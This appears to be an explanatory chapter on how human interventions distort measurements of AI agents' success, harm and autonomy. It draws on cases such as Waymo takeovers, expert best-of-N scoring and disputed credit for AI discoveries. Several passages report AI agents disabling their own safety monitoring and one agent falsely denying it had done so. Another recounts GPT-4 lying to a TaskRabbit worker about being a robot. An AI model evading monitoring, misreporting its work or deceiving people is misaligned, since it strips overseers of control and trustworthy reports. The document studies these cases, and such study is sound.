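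Such a calculation works on agent runs only if the log contains everything that influenced both the operator's decision and the outcome. In the example, the only such influence was whether the agent was stuck. A real operator may also react to a confused tone in the agent's reasoning or to a colleague's remark, and no calculation can adjust for reasons that nobody recorded. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' oversight as a coordinated set of ad hoc, evolving practices, so few ordinary logs are likely to be this complete.

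The analyst also needs a record of the checks at which the operator chose not to intervene, because the weights depend on how often that happened. The weighting also requires that the operator sometimes chose not to intervene in every kind of situation. If every stuck agent got a late hint, no run shows how a stuck agent does without one. If only one stuck agent in 20 got no hint, that run counts 20 times, and its outcome could decide the result.

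### Different operators, different interventions

People disagree about when an agent needs help, even when they are given the same instructions. For *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026), three annotators read a recorded run of 56 actions in which an agent fixed a bug in an astronomy program. Each marked the actions where someone should have told the agent to pause, to reflect or to clarify what it was unsure about. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three.

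| Annotators | Actions both marked | Same verdict | Same verdict expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 48 of 56 | about 44 | 0.349 |
| A and C | 3 | 39 of 56 | about 37 | 0.092 |
| B and C | 0 | 35 of 56 | about 38 | −0.181 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Annotators A and B gave the same verdict on 48 actions, and on 45 of these they agreed that no help was necessary. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that covers all three annotators, was 0.047. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions from such labels.

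The annotators also disagreed about what kind of help to give, with an alpha of 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 for "clarify". One annotator at first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, so Modgil had to discard those labels and explain that interventions should be rare.

One run and three annotators are too few to show how much operators disagree in general. People who read a finished recording may also judge differently from people who must decide while an agent waits. But the agent fixed the bug without any help, so none of the marked actions led to failure. An intervention may therefore be a poor sign that a run was about to fail.

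Operators' habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, with around ten sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Experienced users also more often let it act without any manual approval. The share of sessions run this way rose from about 20% among newer users to more than 40% by the time users had completed 750 sessions.

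Anthropic suggests that new users may interrupt less because they check each action beforehand. It also notes that experienced users may bring more complex tasks, which people interrupt more often. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore can't show how much experience alone changes a person's behaviour.

Many interruptions have little to do with failure. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to do the next step personally. A log that records only "interrupted by user" doesn't distinguish a run that had already been useful from one that was making no progress.

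The number of corrections an analyst finds depends on what they count as a correction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7% of turns, so an analyst who searches the logs only for interruptions would miss most of the steering.

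The same person may also apply a different rule later in a session. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. An approval late in a long session is therefore weaker evidence that the action was safe.

What operators know also affects when they step in. In another version of the experiment by Teo and colleagues, the AI teachers read the student's attempt as it unfolded, without knowing how it would end. They stepped in on 90% of the problems instead of 54%, and on average 18% of the way through the attempt instead of 56%. People who played the teacher on brain teasers stepped in less often and later than the AI teachers. Labels added to a log by an AI model or a reader with hindsight may therefore be a poor guide to what a human operator would have done at the time.

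If a rota decides who watches which run, an analyst can estimate the effect of interventions by comparing operators. Suppose a cautious operator intervenes in 60% of runs and 70% of all their runs succeed, while a relaxed operator intervenes in 20% and 62% succeed. The 40 extra interventions per 100 runs would then have produced 8 extra successes, or one for every five interventions. This estimate assumes that the two operators get similar tasks and give equally good help, but it doesn't require the log to record why either one stepped in.

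### Runs that someone stopped

When an operator ends a run, the log can't show what the agent would have done next. Statisticians call such a run censored. Medical researchers often have censored data, for example when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Their standard methods assume that patients who leave the study early have the same prospects as similar patients who stay. An operator who stops runs that look hopeless violates this assumption.

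Suppose the operator stops 20 of 100 runs after an hour, and 60 of the other 80 succeed. Leaving out the stopped runs gives a success rate of 75%, which is correct only if 15 of the 20 would have succeeded if left to run. If only two would have succeeded, the true rate is 62%. Without further evidence, the analyst can say only that the true rate is between 60% and 80%.

A common alternative is to score what the agent had produced when the run ended. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions. One of the most common reasons for a low rating was that the user ended the session before the agent could deliver anything useful. A low rating for that reason is weak evidence of what the agent could have done.

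Sessions can also be missing from the records altogether. The average rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculated that it would be 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without being recorded and were counted as zero. With 30% abandoned, it would be 51.2. Zero is the lowest possible score, so these calculations may overstate the drop, but an average that leaves out abandoned sessions is probably too high.

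The same uncertainty affects counts of harm. OpenAI automatically stops some developers' agents when its monitoring detects possible misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, developers generally can't resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI also warns that the monitoring can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems, so a stop doesn't prove that the agent was about to cause harm.

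A stop triggered by monitoring doesn't prove that all harm was prevented, because the monitoring runs alongside the agent and an action may have finished before the stop. An operator's refusal of a command is just as hard to interpret. A reader can tell from the log which files the command would have deleted, but not whether another safeguard would have blocked it or whether the agent would have restored the files.

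A report can account for stopped runs by giving a range. If an operator stops 10 of 200 runs just before a risky action, and 2 of the other 190 do harm, the agent's own rate of harmful runs is between 1%, if none of the stopped runs would have done harm, and 6%, if all of them would have. Continuing the ten stopped runs from snapshots in a sealed environment would narrow the range.

### Takeovers in self-driving tests

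Companies that test self-driving cars have the same problem when a safety driver takes the wheel, because nobody learns whether the car would have crashed. The paper *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it with a trained driver on board. When a driver took over, Waymo used simulation to estimate what would have happened if the software had stayed in control.

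The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations added another 29. The rate is about one contact per 340,000 miles counting only the actual ones and one per 130,000 miles counting both, so the safety drivers' interventions had kept more than half of the contacts out of the actual count. Waymo did not expect any of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

The 29 simulated contacts are less certain than the 18 actual ones because they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted. Driving without a safety driver directly checks the simulations, but the paper includes only 65,000 miles of it. At one contact per 130,000 miles, that distance would produce about half a contact on average, far too few to test them.

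Counting how often drivers take over is much easier. California requires companies to report these "disengagements" when the technology fails or when safety requires the driver to take control immediately. For 2019, Baidu reported 6 in about 108,000 miles, or one per 18,000 miles, and Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one per 13,000. With only six disengagements, Baidu's true average could have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, so these figures don't establish that it was ahead of Waymo.

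Waymo objected that the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Kyle Vogt of its rival Cruise pointed out that test drivers also take over out of caution or courtesy to others on the road. A company can reduce its count by choosing quiet roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, though waiting makes the tests more dangerous. A takeover that prevented a serious crash also counts the same as one that prevented nothing.

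Counts of interventions in agent runs have the same faults. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. A better agent, easier tasks or less watchful staff could each cause such a fall. Anthropic also found that the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks had doubled, so less watchful staff alone probably doesn't explain the fall. A falling count is most informative when the same team keeps the same tasks and intervention policy.

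Evaluators of agents have one advantage over Waymo, because a rerun from a snapshot doesn't require them to guess how other drivers would behave.

### What a log of misbehaviour shows

People also cite logs as evidence that an agent misbehaves of its own accord. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while doing ordinary work. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation yet.

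The behaviour was unprompted in the sense that nobody asked the agents to weaken the monitoring. But each agent relied on something a person had written, and the logs can't show whether it would have done the same without those words. They do show that an agent can misread an everyday instruction in this way, which is worrying enough for a company that gives its agents thousands of such instructions.

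The logs also fit more than one motive. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents followed instructions overzealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring. The planned follow-up work includes paired evaluations and continuing the agents' runs many times from the same point (Zorz, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, 2026).

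A paired evaluation could give an agent the same instruction in two versions of a task. In one version the instruction seems to conflict with a safety monitor, and in the other with a harmless component such as a usage counter. If the agent removes the monitor in 12% of runs and the counter in 11%, it is probably careless with anything that gets in its way. If it removes the counter in only 2% of runs but still removes the monitor in 12%, it treats monitoring differently.

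Continuing the run many times from the same history would show how often the agent makes the same choice. One case in 100 would suggest a rare error that people found because they look for such errors, while 60 in 100 would suggest that the instruction and the situation were nearly enough to produce the choice. Neither figure would measure how often the agent misbehaves in everyday work, because OpenAI would have chosen the starting point knowing that misbehaviour had followed.

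In one of the two cases, the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, and the agent falsely said it had not. Asking an agent a question during a run is an intervention, so the log doesn't show that the agent would have told this lie unasked. But Zorz also reports that the agent had already described the work as done without mentioning the monitor, and no question had prompted that omission.

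OpenAI has seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. We can't calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many comparable runs there were in which agents left the monitoring on. Operators also affect the number of cases. They prevent some misbehaviour by stopping runs early, and they can cause some by what they write, as notes encouraging rule-breaking did in the experiment by Sawarni and colleagues.

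Someone who counts misbehaviour in steered runs should separate what the agent did before the first intervention from what it did afterwards, and note any instruction the agent could have read as permission. The steps before the first intervention are the best evidence of what the agent does unprompted, though they probably make the agent look safer than it is.

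## Counting human help when a result is credited to an agent

The best-known example of an AI agent deceiving someone comes from a steered run. In March 2023, OpenAI published a short account of a safety test of GPT-4, then its newest model. In the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

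### The TaskRabbit worker

The test was the work of the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became METR. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* is an annotated transcript of the run, with separate colours for text from the model, the harness and the researcher. It allows a reader to work out who contributed what:

| Part of the run | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The task of hiring a person to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee | The prompt |
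| A TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it | The prompt |
| The clicking and typing in the browser | A researcher, following the agent's commands |
| The job description, the $20 offer and the messages to the worker | GPT-4 |
| The idea of asking the worker to solve a CAPTCHA at the login page | The researcher |
| The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the excuse | GPT-4 |

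The worker opened the account without difficulty, but the login page then showed the agent another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 wrote that it could delegate the problem to another instance of itself, which would have been no better at reading the image. The researcher replaced that line with a note that the agent couldn't solve CAPTCHAs but the worker could. GPT-4 then went back to the chat and asked for help.

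The worker solved one puzzle, the site showed a second, and the worker asked the question about robots. After GPT-4 lied, the worker solved the second puzzle too. That puzzle had expired by the time the agent went to enter the answer, plausibly because having a person operate the browser was slow. The researcher then ended the run, so the agent never logged in.

Journalists at first had only OpenAI's summary, which began with the agent messaging the worker to get a CAPTCHA solved and left out the researcher's hint immediately before that message. Vice wrote that GPT-4 had "tricked, or actively deceived, a real human", but added that some details of the experiment were unclear. Boing Boing (2023) remarked that if you give an AI cash to use TaskRabbit, "apparently anything is possible". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* reversed the roles, describing the model as posing as a blind worker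 on the site.

The transcript did little to correct the story, and the critical essay *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* suggests that very few people have read the transcript. The essay points to the debit card to explain how a program that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA managed to pay anyone.

The run is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie and tell it to a real person when the truth would have interfered with its task. The transcript contains no instruction to lie, although ARC Evals withheld the exact wording of some prompts. But the researchers had already set the agent up to pose as a person under a false name, and its lie continued that pretence.

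The run doesn't show that GPT-4 would have thought of hiring someone, or that it could get past a CAPTCHA by doing so. Without the hint, it probably wouldn't have gone back to the worker at that point, and the worker would have had no reason to ask the question. A single run also can't show how often the model would lie in this situation.

ARC Evals had let people help agents with seemingly trivial problems because it wanted to explore abilities just beyond what current models could do. It stopped doing this for its next report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). In those tests, people changed an agent's behaviour only to get past a refusal, and did not help agents that got stuck.

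### Pricing an expert's choices in bits

Leaving a stuck agent alone makes a failure easy to interpret, but ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a success rate of 10% or of one in a million. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to learn more by letting an expert help and then charging the agent for the help. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how this method, "expert best-of-N", works:

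1. The model generates N possible versions of the agent's next step.
2. The evaluator sorts them by how probable the model considers each one.
3. The expert picks the first one on the list that seems to make progress.
4. The agent continues from there, and the process repeats at the next step.

The expert writes nothing, so the run contains only text that the model might have produced by itself. In the TaskRabbit run, the researcher gave the model a hint that it might not have come up with by itself.

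The simplest way to measure the information in a choice is to count the options. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. Five such choices take 15 bits, and an agent choosing at random would make the same five choices about once in 33,000 attempts (2¹⁵ = 32,768). These bits measure what the expert tells the agent, whereas the bits in Sagawa and Ueda's theorem measure what an operator learns about a physical system.

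A model doesn't consider all its options equally likely, so Phuong and colleagues based the price on rank. If the expert picks option number i on the sorted list, the cost is log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. Converting the bits back into a probability gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task alone:

P(success) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(i_k(i_k + 1)),

where i₁ to i_k are the ranks of the expert's k choices.

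| Rank of the chosen option | Cost in bits | Factor in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 8 | 6.2 | 1/72 |

The factors for all possible ranks add up to 1, so they can be used as assumed probabilities for the places on the list. Five choices at ranks 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 come to 14.9 bits and give an estimate of 1 in 31,104, close to the simple count. But the total for five choices from lists of eight could range from 5 bits (1 in 32), if the expert always picks the first option, to 31 bits (1 in 1.9 billion), if the expert always picks the last.

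### Why the estimates came out too low

Højmark and colleagues tested the formula on ten short tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes complete alone. They ran each task 100 times without help to find the actual success rate. They then ran it three times with an expert, who chose from 16 options at each step. Five of the ten results were:

| Task | Success rate without help | Estimate from the expert's choices |
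|---|---|---|
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 96% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculating a volume of freon | 91% | 0.2% |
| Computing a Collatz sequence | 76% | 13.8% |
| Modifying a program twice | 3% | 0.8% |

The estimate was too low for all ten tasks and put them in the wrong order. Judged by the expert's choices, the freon task looks four times as hard as modifying the program, but the agent completed the freon task 30 times as often. Højmark and colleagues left failed expert runs out of the average, which raises the estimate, so the method's treatment of failures can't explain the low figures.

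The estimate's main fault is that it counts at least one bit for every step, however easy. In the doubling task, the agent submits 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on through eight milestones. If an expert accepts the model's first option all eight times, the model's estimated chance of success is still 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, the figure in the table.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no other way of converting bits into probabilities would fix this. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until it required as many bits as a hard one. The agent's chance of success on the easy task would hardly change, so two tasks with the same number of bits would have very different success rates.

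In theory, each choice should be weighted by the model's probability of making it divided by the expert's. The same kind of reweighting could, in principle, remove the effect of an operator's messages. The weight should be close to 1 when almost any option would work, but the formula never gives more than 1/2.

The formula can also mislead on hard steps. Suppose one option in ten makes progress, and the model's ranking is no better than random. More than half of the time, the expert has to go to the seventh option or further, and the formula then gives 1/56 (under 2%) or less instead of 10%. The average over many runs would be about 8%, but most of that would come from the one run in ten in which the first option happens to be good, and a sample of three runs would usually include no such run.

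An evaluator could avoid the penalty on easy steps by asking the expert how many of the options would make progress. If 15 of 16 would, the step would count as 94% instead of 50%. This takes more of the expert's time, and the expert may not foresee that the agent could recover from a poor choice.

In a safety test, an underestimate is the more dangerous error because it makes a capable agent look harmless. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the method was unreliable for safety decisions.

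### Help before the agent starts

Before asking an expert, Phuong and colleagues tried a method that took less effort. They divided a task into milestones and started the agent at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones, using a solution written by a person. Multiplying the success rates for all the milestones gives an estimated success rate for the whole task. In this method, the human help is work done before the run starts.

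Højmark and colleagues tested a version that used the agent's own successful work as the starting point. When they judged runs only by the final answer, this method also gave estimates that were too low. For seven of the ten tasks, the true rate lay outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. For example, the agent completed 79% of runs on a scavenger hunt through computer folders, but the estimate was 39%. The method counts only solutions that pass through every milestone in order, and agents often solve the task in other ways.

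An agent may also fail every time from every starting point. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what such a record can prove. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. We can then be 97.5% confident that its success rates at the four milestones are not all above about 9%. An agent at that limit on every milestone would pass all four in a row about once in 17,000 tries.

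If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record shows that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. An operator who lets a failed agent resume where it left off, instead of restarting it, can therefore make a dangerous task much more achievable without giving any advice.

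The calculation covers users who guide the agent, but only if their guidance never raises the agent's chance of passing a milestone above what it was in the test. An evaluator can't check this from the test alone, so one who has tested an agent only without help has little basis for a claim about the same agent with a skilled operator.

Some benchmarks report guided and unguided scores separately instead of converting one into the other. Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges from 2024, can be run by giving an agent only the final goal or by taking it through a fixed series of smaller questions. Since every agent gets the same questions, the guided scores are easier to compare than scores from runs in which an expert improvises. They still don't measure how often the agent would succeed alone.

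### What evaluators do in 2026

These methods date from when agents rarely completed long tasks, and evaluators used human help partly to anticipate what a slightly better agent could do. In its 2024 guidelines, METR instead asked evaluators to make a basic effort to get good performance from a model, then sort the remaining failures by whether more effort would easily fix them.

In 2026, evaluators generally either keep people out of the run, as First Proof does, or allow interventions and report each one, as Kapoor and colleagues do.

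Evaluators can also look for hidden ability by giving an agent more computing power instead of a hint. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the usual compute limits changes how capable agents appear, how hard a task they can solve, and how fast the most advanced models seem to improve. Other evaluators can repeat a test with a larger compute budget more easily than a test in which an expert helped.

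### Who found the CRISPR-like system?

When scientists use agents to look for something new, they usually have no score from an unaided run to compare the result with. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its agents had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an unusual repeating sequence in bacterial DNA.

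About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did. Bassi (2026) wrote in Smithsonian Magazine that the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own" (*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*).

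Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the same pattern. The team had been studying the enzymes for four years (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months*, 2026) and had shared its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Anthropic denied having learned from Mestre's conversations. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested (Hunt, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).

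The two sides may disagree partly because "high-level direction" can cover very different amounts of help. A scientist could tell the agents to search viral DNA for anything unusual, which would leave most of the discovery to them, or to look for repeats next to reverse transcriptases, the family of enzymes involved, which would reveal much of the answer. Either instruction would be a single sentence written before the run, so neither would count as an intervention.

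People can also contribute after a run by choosing which result to pursue. If each of the 950 agents had returned one candidate and a scientist had picked the best, that choice would have contributed about ten bits by the simple count. Readers would need to know how many candidates there were and who chose among them to judge how much the agents had done alone.

Anthropic's announcement also describes research in which agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process", and people do all the work in its laboratory. The agents may still have searched largely on their own, but "Claude discovered" doesn't specify how much they did without human help. Anthropic could make this much clearer by publishing the prompts, the list of candidates and the agents' logs.

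These records wouldn't settle every part of the dispute. If the Copenhagen team's unpublished work had reached the model through its training, the agents would have had help that wouldn't appear in any log of the search. Some biologists also objected to the word "discovery" because finding an odd cluster of genes is often easier than working out what it does. That objection would apply equally if a person had found the pattern.

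### Guiding Claude to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, it is easier to judge whether a result is correct separately from how much of it was an agent's own work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

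Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports an independent check of all 175,187 files. They compiled without errors, and the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checking program, written separately from Lean's own, also accepted the proof. People still have to judge whether the Lean theorems match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so Rubinstein presents and explains the statements.

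Rubinstein used Claude Code to run these checks. This doesn't weaken them, because the checking programs apply fixed rules, and anyone can repeat the checks with the published scripts. The proof is valid regardless of how many of its ideas Alpöge supplied.

We depend mainly on Alpöge's account to judge how autonomously Claude worked. Alpöge had been preparing to work on the problem since student days. The work started from two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and Alpöge guided it towards a setting where the same ideas might prove the full hypothesis. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

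Claude suggested repeating a construction called a theta lift √X times for a sum over the numbers up to X, a step Alpöge found astonishing. Alpöge also admits to having little mastery of some of the advanced theory in the proof, and released the proof before fully understanding the mathematics around it. This is good evidence that Claude did much of the later work independently, since it is hard to closely direct work in mathematics you don't know.

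There is much less evidence about whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge's opening ideas. Claude compiled the account's timeline afterwards, and Alpöge says some of its technical entries paraphrase Claude's summary. The account is therefore less reliable than a log would be for establishing exactly who suggested what and when.

A rerun without Alpöge's guidance would be more informative, but the published proof makes it harder to do fairly. A newer model may have learned the proof in training, and an older one could find it online, so an evaluator would need a version of Claude from before the proof was released, with no internet access. The evaluator would also have to decide whether to give Claude Alpöge's two ideas at the start. If Claude had them, the test would measure how well it develops a promising approach rather than whether it can find one.

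Even a detailed log of the successful work wouldn't give a success rate for mathematicians working with Claude. If 200 mathematicians had each spent two months on a famous problem with Claude and only one had solved it, the proof would be just as remarkable, but a company planning its own research would also want to know that the other 199 had failed.

### Disclosure schemes for AI-assisted mathematics

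In early 2026, a group at Google DeepMind proposed that mathematicians publish a standard "human–AI interaction card" with each AI-assisted result, showing the important prompts and the model's responses. The group also proposed rating results on two separate scales, one for mathematical significance and one for autonomy, which ranges from mainly human work through collaboration to essentially autonomous work.

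Rating a result's importance and the agent's autonomy on separate scales keeps readers from taking an impressive theorem as evidence that the agent worked independently. It also lets them count a minor result as good evidence of autonomy if nobody helped with it.

However, the middle level of autonomy covers very different cases. The engineer who sent one line about the database and Alpöge, who worked with the agent over several weeks, both count as collaborators. Readers can see the difference in an interaction card if it includes the messages that contained ideas, not only a selection that makes the model or the mathematician look good.

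A complete record of one run would still leave out some kinds of help:

| Human contribution | Would a log of the successful run show it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem that the model has a chance of solving | Rarely |
| Supplying the opening idea | Yes, if it is in the prompt |
| Giving hints and corrections | Yes |
| Abandoning earlier attempts and learning from them | No |
| Choosing the best of many results | Only if the log covers all the runs |

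A mathematician could cover most of these in a few sentences alongside the interaction record. They could write, for example, "I chose the problem because a similar one had recently fallen. Four earlier attempts failed, and I took the main idea for this one from the third. I sent 31 messages. Six contained mathematical ideas, and the rest asked the model to continue or explain. I did not edit its reasoning." A reader who doubted the classification of the six messages could check it against the record.

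Disclosure depends on honest and fairly complete reporting, and both companies and mathematicians have reasons to emphasise their own part. First Proof avoids relying on such reports by running the systems itself, but that works only for problems chosen in advance. Someone who finds an unexpected result during ordinary work can only report afterwards how it happened.

A report should mention the most important help in the same sentence as the result, because many people will read only that sentence. For the TaskRabbit run, that sentence could have been "Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person, and after a researcher suggested asking that person to solve a CAPTCHA, GPT-4 lied about being a robot."
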